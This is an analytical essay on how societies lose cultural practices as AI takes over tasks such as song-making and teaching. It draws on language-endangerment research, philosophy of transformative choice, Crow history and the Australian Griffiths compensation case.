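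3. Harmful variants spread too, but the worst of them tended to disappear when the communities they damaged failed.
4. AI systems can increasingly create, choose and distribute variants themselves, so a variant may succeed because machines reproduce it easily.
5. As people become less necessary to culture, there is less to stop it from developing in ways that harm them.

They expect people to adopt AI for ordinary reasons. Affection and patience are scarce among humans, and AI systems can supply them without limit. Once enough conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it will miss out on much of social life. Societies also need time to learn to resist a new kind of influence, as they did with spam, and AI may speed up cultural change so much that they don't have that time.

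Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme outcome in which culture develops mostly among AI systems, and people can neither understand it nor benefit from it. They also describe a milder one in which human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare the milder outcome to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists can produce more elaborate work and share it more widely than before, but which have little influence in the states around them. They don't consider this outcome obviously bad, but people would be much less able to steer how culture develops.

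The comparison with Indigenous cultures shows that influence and continuity are separate. A people with little influence over the wider society can still bring up its own children, and its culture then continues by Patten's test, much as the French settlers' culture did under British rule. The town is in nearly the opposite position because it still governs itself but has handed over the teaching. It is also unclear how far the fifth step applies to the town. Its AI systems depend on a council that pays for them, so the council could still stop funding a song or custom that made people miserable, provided somebody traced the misery to it.

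The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would let all this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe economic pressure changing culture and culture then weakening politics, but hardly consider that people might notice, organise and push back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters have recently gone on strike for rules on AI. A child with an AI carer might grow attached to it, or feel controlled and rebel. Jedlička therefore expects different societies to take different paths, some of them violent.

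Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't. This is plausible for firms, which can go bankrupt, but less so for a family that sings its own songs at a funeral. Patten's examples also partly support Jedlička, because groups that fear for their culture often seek control of schools and the media.

But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. The critique shows that more outcomes are possible than the scenario allows, but not how likely they are. It also depends on people having a grievance. The town's inhabitants say they are satisfied, and if Sahoo is right that cultural displacement keeps people from noticing it, they may never have a grievance.

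### When an act no longer makes sense

Patten's test depends on who brings up the next generation, and linguists judge how secure a language is partly by whether children still learn it. A people could pass both tests and still lose something that had held their lives together. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes such a loss among the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains.

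Crow life once centred on hunting buffalo and on war with neighbouring peoples, especially the Sioux. A warrior won honour by counting coup, which could mean striking an armed enemy or planting a stick in the ground during a battle to show that no enemy would get past it. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, the Crow had moved to a reservation, and the United States government had forbidden fighting between tribes. When their chief Plenty Coups told his life story, he stopped at the disappearance of the buffalo and said, "After this nothing happened," though he lived until 1932 and had a long political career after the move.

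Lear takes this remark seriously as a claim about what had become possible. A man on the reservation could still push a stick into the ground, but it would no longer count as planting a coup-stick, because there was no longer a battle for it to be part of. This is different from lacking an opportunity. A chess player without a board can't give checkmate tonight, but if the institution of chess disappeared, no movement of a piece would be checkmate. Lear thinks the Crow lost the standards by which they had judged whether a life was going well, since even everyday tasks such as cooking had counted as preparation for hunting or war.

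The Crow survived as a people. Parents went on raising Crow children, although government and mission schools took over part of the work. By Patten's test, then, Crow culture continued at least in part. Lear's account shows how much we can leave out when we say that a culture continued. The same may be true of Quebec, where a devout mother who had hoped all her life that her son would become a priest might have found that the honour no longer meant much to her neighbours.

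The town's loss is milder. Nobody starved its people or confined them to a reservation, and they still hold funerals where a song makes sense. But giving one may have changed. If neighbours once had a duty to give a widow a song, and everyone now expects it to come from an AI system, then a neighbour who composes one is giving her an unusual present rather than fulfilling a duty, because nobody recognises the duty any more.

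Such a change most hurts people who learned the old standards and then had to live without them. In the town, this is an old singer of the second generation, whose skill once earned respect and now seems to people like a hobby. Her great-grandchildren have their own standards and don't find their lives puzzling. The council could regain control of the schools next year by giving their children human teachers. Making a song something that neighbours owe one another would be much harder, because that depends on what everyone in the town expects.

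## How the loss of languages and ways of life is measured and valued

A language can disappear even though all its speakers live out their lives, if their children grow up speaking another one. Linguists have spent more than thirty years measuring how close languages are to disappearing and arguing about how much their loss would matter. Their methods are among the best available for judging a loss like the town's.

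### Measuring whether a language will last

Language vitality is how securely people use a language and pass it on to their children. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), a guide by a group of experts, lists nine factors to consider:

1. whether children learn the language from their parents
2. how many people speak it
3. what share of the community speaks it
4. in which settings, and on which topics, people use it
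5. whether they also use it in new settings, such as broadcasting and the internet
6. what books and teaching materials exist
7. how governments and other institutions treat it
8. how members of the community feel about it
9. how well linguists have documented it

Assessors count the speakers and grade each of the other factors from 0 to 5. The experts advise against adding up the grades. In one of their examples, most speakers are grandparents (grade 2) and use the language mainly at ceremonies and festivals (grade 2), but most of the community wants to keep it (grade 4). The average, 2.7, would hide both that the language has little time left and that people want to save it. Either the community or outsiders can do the assessment, but the method assumes that somebody has already surveyed how people there use the language (Dwyer 2011).

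The Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS) gives each language a single grade instead. Lewis and Simons (2010) created it in *Assessing Endangerment* by combining an older scale by the linguist Joshua Fishman with the categories used by UNESCO and by Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. EGIDS has 13 levels. Levels 0 to 5 mostly reflect how far a language's use extends beyond the home, from international business down to informal writing. The remaining levels depend on which generations speak the language.

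| Level | Who still uses the language |
|---|---|
| 6a Vigorous | All generations, and children learn it as their first language |
| 6b Threatened | All generations, but only some parents pass it on |
| 7 Shifting | Parents use it among themselves but not with their children |
| 8a Moribund | Only grandparents speak it actively |
| 8b Nearly extinct | A few grandparents or older people, who rarely have anyone to speak it with |
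| 9 Dormant | Nobody speaks it fluently, but a community still identifies with it |
| 10 Extinct | Nobody speaks it or identifies with it |

For a language that people use mainly at home, Lewis and Simons ask whether all parents pass it on and, if not, which is the youngest generation of fluent speakers. When a language is being revived, they ask instead which is the oldest generation that has become fluent again.

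According to Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages*, scholars generally agree that the most important measure of whether a language is endangered is whether children are learning it. Children who never learn a language can't teach it to their own children. The number of speakers is a poor measure of endangerment. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of Domari, which is endangered despite having more than a quarter of a million speakers, and the Papuan language Neko, which is not endangered despite having only hundreds.

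Partial transmission can also end a language. Suppose that 70% of the children of each generation's speakers learn it, and that the population stays the same size. The share who still speak it after n generations is then

share of speakers = 0.7ⁿ

After four generations, 24% are left. Most speakers' children learned the language in each generation, so a family might reasonably have thought little was changing. Lewis and Simons say that few people at the "threatened" level may sense any danger. The scale can detect this drift early because it records what children learn and doesn't depend on adults noticing a loss.

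### How many languages are disappearing

Bromham and colleagues looked for the causes of endangerment in data on 6,511 spoken languages, 37% of which were at EGIDS level 6b or worse. They tested 51 possible predictors, such as climate, income, land use and education policy. Neighbouring and related languages tend to resemble each other, so they adjusted for this before deciding which predictors mattered.

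Languages with fewer first-language speakers were more endangered. Languages that bordered many others were less endangered on average, so contact with other languages did not seem to be a threat in itself. People who deal with their neighbours often learn a second language and keep their first. But languages were more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent more years at school. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads connect remote communities to towns, commerce and central government, which give people reasons to switch languages.

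These are correlations, and the best model explained only 34% of the variation in endangerment. The model could not include past massacres or policies of taking children from their parents. The schooling figures are national averages, which may hide large differences between a capital city and a remote village.

The study's forecast uses a simpler method. For each language that children were no longer reliably learning, the researchers estimated its speakers' ages and calculated how many would still be alive at later dates. They predicted that the rate of loss would at least triple within 40 years, and that at least 1,500 languages would have no first-language speakers left by 2100 unless people intervened. A third of those languages had little or no documentation. The forecast is cautious in assuming that languages children were still learning normally will remain safe.

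Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) reports a similar but more recent figure, with 3,193 of 7,159 languages (44%) endangered. The rise from 37% is not evidence of a trend, because the two counts cover different sets of languages. University of Amsterdam's *More than half of now living languages endangered* (2018) describes a still higher estimate, from researchers who combined three databases. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) counts a language as living even if nobody speaks it as a first language, as long as a community still identifies with it.

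According to the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror, about 3.5 languages currently become extinct each year, and 88.1 million people speak an endangered one. Losing 1,500 languages by 2100 would mean an average of about 19 a year. The two rates can be consistent because a language's last speakers die decades after children stop learning it. Bromham and colleagues borrow the term "extinction debt" from biology for losses that are already on their way. A count of languages that have died is therefore a poor measure of how many people have stopped passing on their language.

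The losses also began much earlier than many people assume. Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) describes a study by Blasi and colleagues, who modelled the number of languages over the past 12,000 years because no counts exist for most of that period. The number probably started at around 4,500 to 6,200, rose with the population, and peaked between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago. Science News' *The golden age of language was a few thousand years ago* puts the peak at 20,000 to 75,000. If so, most of the languages spoken at the peak disappeared without recognisable successors, and much of the decline came before European colonialism.

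### The 1992 exchange

Today's debate about whether such losses matter largely began in 1992, when the linguist Kenneth Hale and several colleagues published a set of articles on endangered languages in the journal *Language*. One colleague, Michael Krauss, estimated that 90% of the world's languages would be dead or doomed within a century. He thought linguists would disgrace themselves if they let most of their subject matter vanish while they worked on other things.

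Hale wrote about Damin, a special language that initiated Lardil men in northern Australia once used. It had fewer than 200 words, but they were so general that men could combine them to talk about almost anything. Hale considered Damin a great intellectual achievement and thought its disappearance was a loss, even though hardly anyone outside the community had known it existed.

Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician who had recorded many endangered languages, replied in the same journal that year. He thought linguists should describe the facts of a language's situation and leave its speakers to decide what to do about it. Ladefoged had once asked a speaker of Dahalo, a small Kenyan language, whether his teenage sons spoke it. The man said they could understand it but spoke only Swahili. He was smiling and seemed proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged did not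 think he was in a position to tell the man he was wrong.

The linguist Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Gaelic in the far north of Scotland, answered that later generations might not share the father's view. Descendants of people who gave up a language often regret the loss, and by then they can't easily get the language back. *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026) quotes David Crystal making the related point that a community that abandons its language decides for descendants who will have no choice.

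Both sides have a point, but they partly address different questions, since Ladefoged is concerned with who has the authority to decide and Hale with what is at stake in the decision. The Dahalo father could have every right to raise his sons in Swahili and still be giving up something valuable. Whether he is depends on what makes a language worth keeping.

### Knowledge and world view

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, shares the widespread feeling that it is sad when languages die, but doubts that the usual arguments justify this feeling. One argument is that a language contains knowledge found nowhere else. For example, the journalist Judith Thurman, whom Davis quotes, reports that the Hanunóo of the Philippines have forty expressions for types of soil. Drug researchers studying folk remedies made from the rosy periwinkle found vinblastine, which doctors now use against Hodgkin's disease.

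In reply, Davis quotes the philosopher Nikhil Krishnan, who points out that languages also preserve mistakes. English speakers once counted whales as fish, and their understanding improved when they stopped. Davis adds that a language from an unexplored forest is much more likely to contain unknown natural history than a local dialect in a well-travelled part of Europe.

Linguists also learn from languages with unusual features, such as a grammar that requires speakers to show whether they saw something themselves or heard it from others. Davis accepts that this is a strong reason to record such a language carefully. But a good written grammar and a collection of recordings would serve most scientific purposes, and they cost far less than sustaining a community of speakers. The town could likewise fill an archive with funeral songs and interviews about how people made them, although an archive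 would preserve a skill less fully than a fact about soil.

A more ambitious argument is that each language carries its own way of seeing the world. Suzanne Romaine gives the example of an old Hawaiian compound for sulphur that means "excrement of Pele", the volcano goddess. It belongs to a network of words and stories connecting people, plants and gods. Hawaiians who use the newer word *sulufura*, from English, lose that connection. But Davis wonders whether these are different views of the world or colourful myths that people could tell just as well in English.

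Experiments have found that language affects thought, but usually only a little. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. In one test, Russian speakers had to say which of two blue squares matched a third. They were on average 124 milliseconds faster when the two colors had different Russian names, while English speakers showed no such difference. An advantage that small would not justify paying for a school system. Davis allows that there might be deeper differences that nobody knows how to test, since people express their world view mostly in words.

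### Beauty and attachment

Many people would say that a language deserves protection as a great human creation, whatever we can learn from it. On this view, which Hale took of Damin, a language has final value, as a cathedral does. The difficulty is that a living language keeps changing. Chaucer's English, now gone, was as much a treasure as many languages that people want to save, and Davis seriously asks whether we should weep for it or try to revive it.

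One difference is that English speakers never stopped passing on their language, so Chaucer's English gradually became ours. Dahalo will not turn into Swahili in this way. By Patten's test of cultural continuity, English has changed, while the shift from Dahalo to Swahili may be a loss. But this answer depends on the language's history, and someone who cares only about beauty has no obvious reason to prefer a slow transformation to a replacement if the results are equally beautiful.

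According to Davis, the philosopher Neil Levy also thinks that we value languages only if they have the right kind of history. Levy's reason is that nobody feels strongly about preserving invented languages such as Esperanto. Davis is less sure, because Esperanto is about 140 years old and has native speakers and a literature. If Levy is right, a language, much like Korsgaard's frying pan or the pen Lincoln used, is valuable because of its role in people's lives.

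The philosopher Rebecca Roache examines this kind of value in an essay for *Aeon* magazine. She begins with Boa Senior, the last speaker of the Andamanese language Aka-Bo, who died in 2010 after decades with nobody to talk to in it. Roache notes that part of our sadness at her story has nothing to do with language. Colonisers had oppressed her people and she was lonely, which would have been bad even if everyone had spoken Hindi.

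People often dismiss the remaining value as sentimental. An old eraser may be precious to the person who has used it for decades, and it would be cruel to destroy it, but nobody would expect the public to pay for its upkeep. Roache takes this comparison seriously, but replies that minority languages are scientifically interesting as well. One could also reply that many people share an attachment to a language, unlike the eraser, and that governments already spend money on objects of shared attachment such as war memorials and national parks.

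Sentimental value depends on somebody having the sentiment. Davis's ancestors mostly spoke Yiddish, but he learned Hebrew at school and has never regretted not learning Yiddish. He concludes only that if a community wants to preserve its language, others should respect that. On this view, there would be no reason to revive song-making in the fourth generation, where nobody wants to, but there would have been a good reason to help the second-generation singer who did.

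Attachment to a language can also conflict with what saving it requires. School hours are limited, and the language children learn there may differ from the one their grandparents loved. Romaine found that Basque, Irish and Hawaiian tend to lose their most complicated features when children learn them mainly in class. Revivalists also quarrel over which version is the true one. In 2004 a welcome mat at a council office in Cornwall caused a dispute about how to spell "welcome" in Cornish, and the council responded with signs showing all the different spellings.

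### Well-being

If losing a language made people ill or unhappy, there would be a reason to keep it besides sentiment or beauty. The best-known evidence comes from a 2007 study of First Nations communities in British Columbia, Canada, by Darcy Hallett, Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde. They divided about 150 communities, known as bands, by whether at least half their members reported being able to hold a conversation in an Aboriginal language, and compared youth suicide rates between the two groups.

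The youth suicide rate was about 13 per 100,000 in the bands with more language knowledge and about 97 per 100,000 in the others. Language knowledge also predicted youth suicide better than six other signs of what the researchers call cultural continuity could on their own. Those signs included self-government and control over schools and health services.

This is a very large difference, but the study can't show that language caused it. Only a few bands reached the threshold, and in small populations a single death can change the rate greatly. Bands that kept their languages may also have differed in other ways, such as being more remote or having lost fewer children to residential schools, where staff punished pupils for speaking their own languages. The study compared communities rather than individuals, so we don't know whether the people who died spoke the language.

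Studying an ancestral language might improve people's lives, but Davis also notes that people whose lives are going better may be more willing to study one. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to follow communities before and after they started teaching a language, preferably alongside similar communities that had not started yet.

Even if language did protect these young people, it would be hard to apply the result to the town, because the bands had lost languages through a policy that also broke up families, while the town lost its songs as people were getting healthier and more satisfied. But the study does suggest that a shared practice can matter to people in ways that someone who saw it only as a means of communication would not think of.

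### Injustice

Another reason to object to the death of a language is how it came about. The Endangered Languages Project's *Endangered Languages Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that laws or violence sometimes force people to stop using a language, and that others give it up because they could not otherwise earn a living. UNESCO's experts think that many indigenous peoples have come to see their languages as worthless because of how others treated them. Davis considers deliberate suppression the clearest case, and cites the treatment of Irish, Welsh, Kurdish and Native American languages.

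This argument also weakens Ladefoged's example. A father who is pleased that his sons speak Swahili may have chosen freely, or he may have known that Dahalo would keep them poor. UNESCO's experts say the choice between two languages is often a false one, because children can learn both and will have better chances if they do.

But an unjust process can produce something good. Krishnan describes how French governments turned speakers of Occitan, Breton and Basque into speakers of French, often by humiliating them. As a result, a Breton farmer and a lawyer from Provence could read the same newspaper and serve on the same jury. Someone can condemn how this happened without wanting to undo the result.

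The argument from injustice explains why a government that suppressed a language owes something to its speakers, but it gives no reason to regret the loss of a language that its speakers gave up without pressure. In the terms used for the town, injustice is a process complaint, while beauty and knowledge support a loss complaint. Many endangered languages give grounds for both, so it is hard to tell how much of our regret comes from each.

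### Putting a price on cultural loss

When a government has to compensate a community it has wronged, someone must decide how much a cultural loss is worth. Australia's High Court did this in *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019). The claimants, the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples, held native title, a right to land under their own laws and customs, in and around the town of Timber Creek. Between 1980 and 1996, the Northern Territory's government granted some of this land to others and built public works on it, which ended or reduced the claimants' rights over about 1.27 square kilometres.

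The court assessed three things separately:

| What the court counted | Amount (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Economic value of the lost rights | 320,250 |
| Interest on that value | 910,100 |
| Cultural loss | 1,300,000 |
| Total | 2,530,350 |

The court set the economic part of the award at half the land's market value, because the claimants had been entitled to live, hunt and hold ceremonies there but not to keep other people out or exploit the land commercially.

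The cultural part had no market price. The judges asked how the claimants were connected to their land under their own laws, and how each government act had affected that connection. Water tanks, for example, stood on the path of the Dingo Dreaming, an ancestral story that runs through the landscape. The claimants also felt that they had failed in their duty to look after the country. The High Court compared the damage to holes punched in a painting, where assessing only the missing pieces of canvas would greatly underestimate the harm to the picture.

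The trial judge had set the figure at $1.3 million after hearing the claimants' evidence, taking into account that they had lived with the loss for about three decades and would continue to. The High Court upheld the figure and ruled that the test was what the Australian community would regard as fair. The payment went to the group as a whole because the loss was shared.

The Northern Territory and the federal government argued that $1.3 million was far too much, particularly compared with the value of the land. The claimants objected to the economic part because they thought their rights were worth as much as full ownership. Lawyers complained that the judgment gives little guidance for other cases. Nothing in the reasoning shows why the figure should be $1.3 million and not $600,000 or $3 million, and a court dealing with a larger area can't simply scale up the figure.

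This vagueness is a weakness, but courts also put figures on pain and grief without a formula, and the alternative would have been to award nothing for the larger part of the harm. The case also shows that a cultural loss can be much greater than the economic value of the thing lost, since the court valued it at about four times as much, before interest. That ratio isn't a general measure, because it reflects one community's bond with one place and the court's sense of what Australians would accept. The payment also doesn't mean that the claimants would have sold the Dreaming site for the same sum.

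### Keeping a practice alive

UNESCO's Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage, also from 2003, is meant to prevent losses rather than compensate for them. It covers practices, knowledge and skills that communities recognise as part of their heritage and pass from one generation to the next, such as rituals, crafts, performing arts and oral traditions. States that join must draw up inventories of this heritage with the communities' participation, and a separate international list covers practices in urgent need of help.

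Under the convention, "safeguarding" means keeping a practice viable, which can include recording, teaching and reviving it. A museum could keep every instrument from the town's weddings in perfect condition without helping to keep song-making viable. The convention also says that communities constantly recreate such heritage, so a state's promise to safeguard a festival can still apply after the festival changes.

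The convention mentions language only as a vehicle for other heritage, so it does not protect languages for their own sake. But the linguist Rieks Smeets points out that some of this heritage, such as oral traditions, depends entirely on language, and he expects measures to safeguard that heritage to cover language too.

The convention doesn't require anyone to estimate how much a practice is worth, which avoids the problem of price but also gives a government no way to choose between funding a dying craft and funding a new clinic. Official recognition may itself change a practice, for instance if people start to perform a mourning ritual for visitors. And the convention covers only practices that a community recognises as its own. In the town's second generation, the remaining singers could have asked for help. By the fourth, nobody regards song-making as their heritage, so there may be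 nothing left to safeguard under the convention's definition.

### What carries over to AI-driven change

The most useful idea to borrow is to measure transmission. Studies of AI mostly test whether adults who already have a skill get worse at it. A linguist would ask which generation is the youngest that can do it unaided, and whether all parents or teachers are passing it on. Someone who had asked this about song-making in the town would have noticed the problem while there were still plenty of good singers. School surveys could answer the same questions about essay-writing or mental arithmetic within a few years.

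An assessor could adapt UNESCO's other factors in the same way, for example by asking in which settings people still write their own letters and whether they use the skill for anything new. The factor about new settings needs no adaptation, since a small language that AI systems handle badly has failed to enter an important one.

Bromham and colleagues' finding about contact may also apply to AI. Living next to speakers of another language did not seem to endanger a language, but schooling and roads did, perhaps because they gave people reasons to switch. Similarly, how much people use AI may matter less than whether schools and employers still give them reasons to do things themselves. This is only an analogy, but researchers could test it by comparing schools with similar access to AI but different rules about unaided work.

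Asking the people affected is also worth copying, but their answers can be used to predict what will happen or to judge what ought to happen, and the two are easy to confuse. UNESCO's experts give a language their lowest grade for community attitudes when nobody cares if it is lost, because indifference makes it likely to disappear. Ladefoged was making a judgement when he treated a speaker's contentment as a reason to leave him alone. The fourth generation's indifference shows that song-making is unlikely to return, but it doesn't settle whether the town is worse off without it. It would help to ask the singers of the second generation too, while they are alive.

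Other parts of the comparison fail. Children who lose one language nearly always gain another, in which they can joke, argue and pray. The town's children lost more in this respect, because no new way of making songs replaced the old one. But they can still understand their great-grandparents' songs, so they lost less than the Dahalo speaker's grandchildren, who may not understand a word he said.

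Languages also usually give way to the language of a more powerful group, so people can call the loss an injustice, and the claimants in the *Griffiths* case had someone to sue. The Endangered Languages Project says that a language rarely becomes endangered while its community is stable and thriving, but the town was both. Some communities will also be giving way to a more powerful group if they have to adopt AI systems that companies elsewhere designed for other people. But when everyone gives up an ability together, it may be that nobody took it from them.

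AI-driven change may also leave no outside observers. A linguist who records the last speakers of a language still has her own language, and can compare those speakers with neighbours who have kept theirs. If every society stopped composing songs, nobody could make that comparison from experience. The ancient loss of languages that Blasi and colleagues reconstructed went largely unnoticed for a similar reason, since most surviving records come from the societies whose languages were spreading. Researchers who want a comparison for AI-driven change would therefore have to arrange it early, by recording what people can do now and following communities that choose to live without AI systems.

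## Choosing, or drifting into, a life one cannot yet judge

In the voted town, the first generation debates the change and approves it. Many people would think this is better than drifting to the same result. But the voters have never lived as the fourth generation does, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can rationally choose a life so unlike their own.

### Paul's argument

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. She starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like.

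Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches people something they could not have learned without it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. A transformative experience in the full sense does both, as having a child does for most people. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

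1. People usually decide whether to have a child by comparing what they think parenthood would be like for them with what childlessness would be like.
2. To decide rationally in this way, they must put at least a rough value on each outcome.
3. That value depends on what the experience is like.
4. Nobody can know what having a child is like before having one.
5. So they can't put even a rough value on parenthood, and it is not rational to choose either parenthood or childlessness on this basis.

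The second step comes from decision theory, which recommends the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = (probability × value) of each possible outcome, added together

Suppose a couple think there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 60 to them and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20. The expected value is 42 − 6 = 36, so they should have a child if they value a childless life at less than 36. Paul objects that the couple can't work out values like 60 and −20 before they become parents. More cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't avoid the problem, because they also require a value for each outcome. Personal transformation adds a further difficulty, because parenthood might change the couple's preferences. Even if they could find out beforehand how it would feel, they would have to decide whether to go by their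 current preferences or their later ones.

Paul objects only to choosing on the basis of an imagined experience. She thinks people can rationally have a child because they need an heir or more hands on the farm, though she adds that the experience could turn out so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Similarly, the town's first generation could vote for longer lives without claiming to know how those lives would feel.

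The argument also fits some of the town's choices better than others. A first-generation singer already knows what it is like to make a song, and probably knows a few people who can't. But she may be unable to imagine not minding that she couldn't make one. A fourth-generation council considering whether to bring song-making back would be much more like Mary, since none of its members has ever made a song.

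### Testimony, surveys and discovery

Even if nobody knows in advance what parenthood is like, its value may still be knowable. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet. Thousands of customers have gone in, and all of them greatly valued the experience, which was unlike any they had had before. A newcomer has no idea what happens inside but has excellent reason to think she will be glad she went. Similarly, most of us know that torture would be terrible without knowing what it is like.

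Reports about parenthood are less uniform, but Dougherty and colleagues think mixed testimony can still guide a choice. If half the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer can estimate a 50% chance of liking it. People can also watch how others behave, or compare the new experience with familiar ones. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about how much he would enjoy being a father.

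Surveys are a more systematic kind of testimony. The surveys Paul cites mostly suggest that parents with children at home are somewhat less satisfied with life than other people, though she calls the evidence mixed. She finds it bizarre to decide whether to have a child on this basis. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one only because of the figures. Paul thinks Sally would be ignoring her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Sally has simply learned more about what would satisfy those preferences. This seems right, since someone who cancels a dinner because of bad reviews is not ignoring her own taste in food.

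Knowing which figures apply is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example based on work by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't rely on the figure of one half. A prospective parent may similarly belong to some unusual group without knowing it.

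A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, mentioned by Villiger (2024) in *Transformative Experience*, found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is evidence against treating transformative choices as a special case, although people could be equally bad at predicting both.

New parents remember being childless, so they can compare the two. In the town, it is harder to find people who can make such a comparison. The fourth generation can say that its life is good, but not how it compares with a life that included making songs. The second-generation singers are best placed to judge, because they knew both ways of life. People in the one-year town have also known both, although by December their preferences have changed too.

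Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. A couple could have a child because they want to find out what parenthood is like and who they will become, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. If the unknown value of an experience can outweigh everything else, it can presumably outweigh the value of finding out. The desire for discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two new lives that would both be revealing. And it seems a poor reason to make a choice that mostly affects others. A first-generation voter curious about the town's future would be dead before it arrived, and the people living in it would have had no say.

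### Opting, converting and drifting

Parenthood at least involves a decision that people recognise as important. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from the 1980s, distinguishes such decisions from other ways in which people change their lives. She thinks ordinary decision theory works for middle-sized decisions but not for very small ones, such as taking one of several identical sweets, or for very big ones. She calls making a big decision "opting", and gives four conditions for it:

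1. The decision is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and desires.
2. It is irrevocable, or reversing it would be prohibitively expensive.
3. The person believes that there is a genuine choice, and that it meets the first two conditions.
4. The rejected option stays in the person's mind, and may become a yardstick for judging how life has gone.

Her reason for doubting that people can opt rationally is close to Paul's. People judge options by their present beliefs and desires, and a big decision replaces these with others they can't foresee. She adds that "rational" here means choosing the best option, and that someone who can't do this may still choose reasonably.

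If part of the third condition is missing, the change is a conversion or a case of drifting.

| | Does the person see a genuine choice? | Does the person see how big it is? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes | Edward VIII gives up the throne for the woman he loves |
| Converting | No, there seems to be no other way | Yes | Tolstoy, probably, when he goes to live among peasants |
| Drifting | Yes | No, or only in retrospect | Someone ends up in a career through a series of small commitments |

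The town clearly drifts into its new way of life. A father who asks an AI system to draft a letter of condolence knows he is making a decision, but he thinks it concerns only one letter. The rejected option doesn't linger either, since nobody in the fourth generation thinks about the life the town might have had.

Drifting can turn out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love develops through steps such as a smile, a coffee and a dinner, none of which transforms anyone, until two people share a life they could not have imagined decades earlier. Few such couples would regret that they never decided on all of it in advance.

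Small steps can also be a deliberate strategy. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that a woman unsure about marrying a man could live with him first, and that an academic offered a post abroad could go for a term. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* calls this "testing the waters". This differs from drifting because the person knows what the steps may lead to and keeps the option of going back. The town could have tried AI tutors for a year while its teachers kept their jobs. But once the teachers had retired and nobody had trained to replace them, continuing with the tutors would no longer have been a trial.

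Ullmann-Margalit also thinks some drifters deceive themselves, because they ignore signs of where they are heading that an informed observer would recognise. This charge would be harsh against the town's first generation, but it is more plausible against a second-generation council that knew only a handful of singers were left and kept treating each new system as a minor purchase.

### When nobody makes the choice

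Ullmann-Margalit considers only personal decisions. She sets aside decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. In a later version of her essay, quoted in *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem 2020), she calls opting "a gamble on one's future self". In the voted town, the vote is mostly a gamble on other people's selves, because the voters' great-grandchildren will differ from them far more than the voters will ever differ from their younger selves.

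In the original town, nobody makes this gamble. Most of the decisions are middle-sized, and Paul's argument hardly applies to them, since a mother has a fair idea of what it would be like for her son to have help with fractions. Every family can weigh its options properly and choose the best one. Still, nobody assesses the overall result, because nobody ever has it as an option. Someone who drifts into a career can later look back and wish she had chosen differently, but the people who took the town's first steps die before anyone can see where those steps led.

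A council can partly make up for this. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit points out that marrying is rare in one person's life but common in a society, so institutions can approach such decisions differently from the people who make them. A council could likewise see that two hundred families had each made the same small choice, even though each family knew only about its own.

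It might not see anything wrong, however. Ullmann-Margalit came to think that people can't give reasons for their most fundamental values, because all their reasons already depend on those values. Ben-Menahem objects that people often criticise their values by looking at the consequences. Those who lose faith in communism or in life on a kibbutz usually begin by disliking the results, and only then question the ideology. This is a good answer for individuals and probably for societies, but it requires somebody to dislike the results, and the fourth generation likes them.

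### The self-torturer

The townspeople might also have taken steps that were each worth taking and still ended up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) shows how this could happen to one person who knows all the facts.

A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (no current) to 1,000 (agony), and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try all the settings, but he then has to return to his current one and decide whether to go up one step for $10,000. If he goes up, he can never permanently go back down.

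At each setting it seems sensible to continue, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After 1,000 steps he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return the money to be back at 0. His preferences therefore go round in a circle. With ≻ meaning "is preferred to", they are

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, …, 1,000 ≻ 999, but 0 ≻ 1,000

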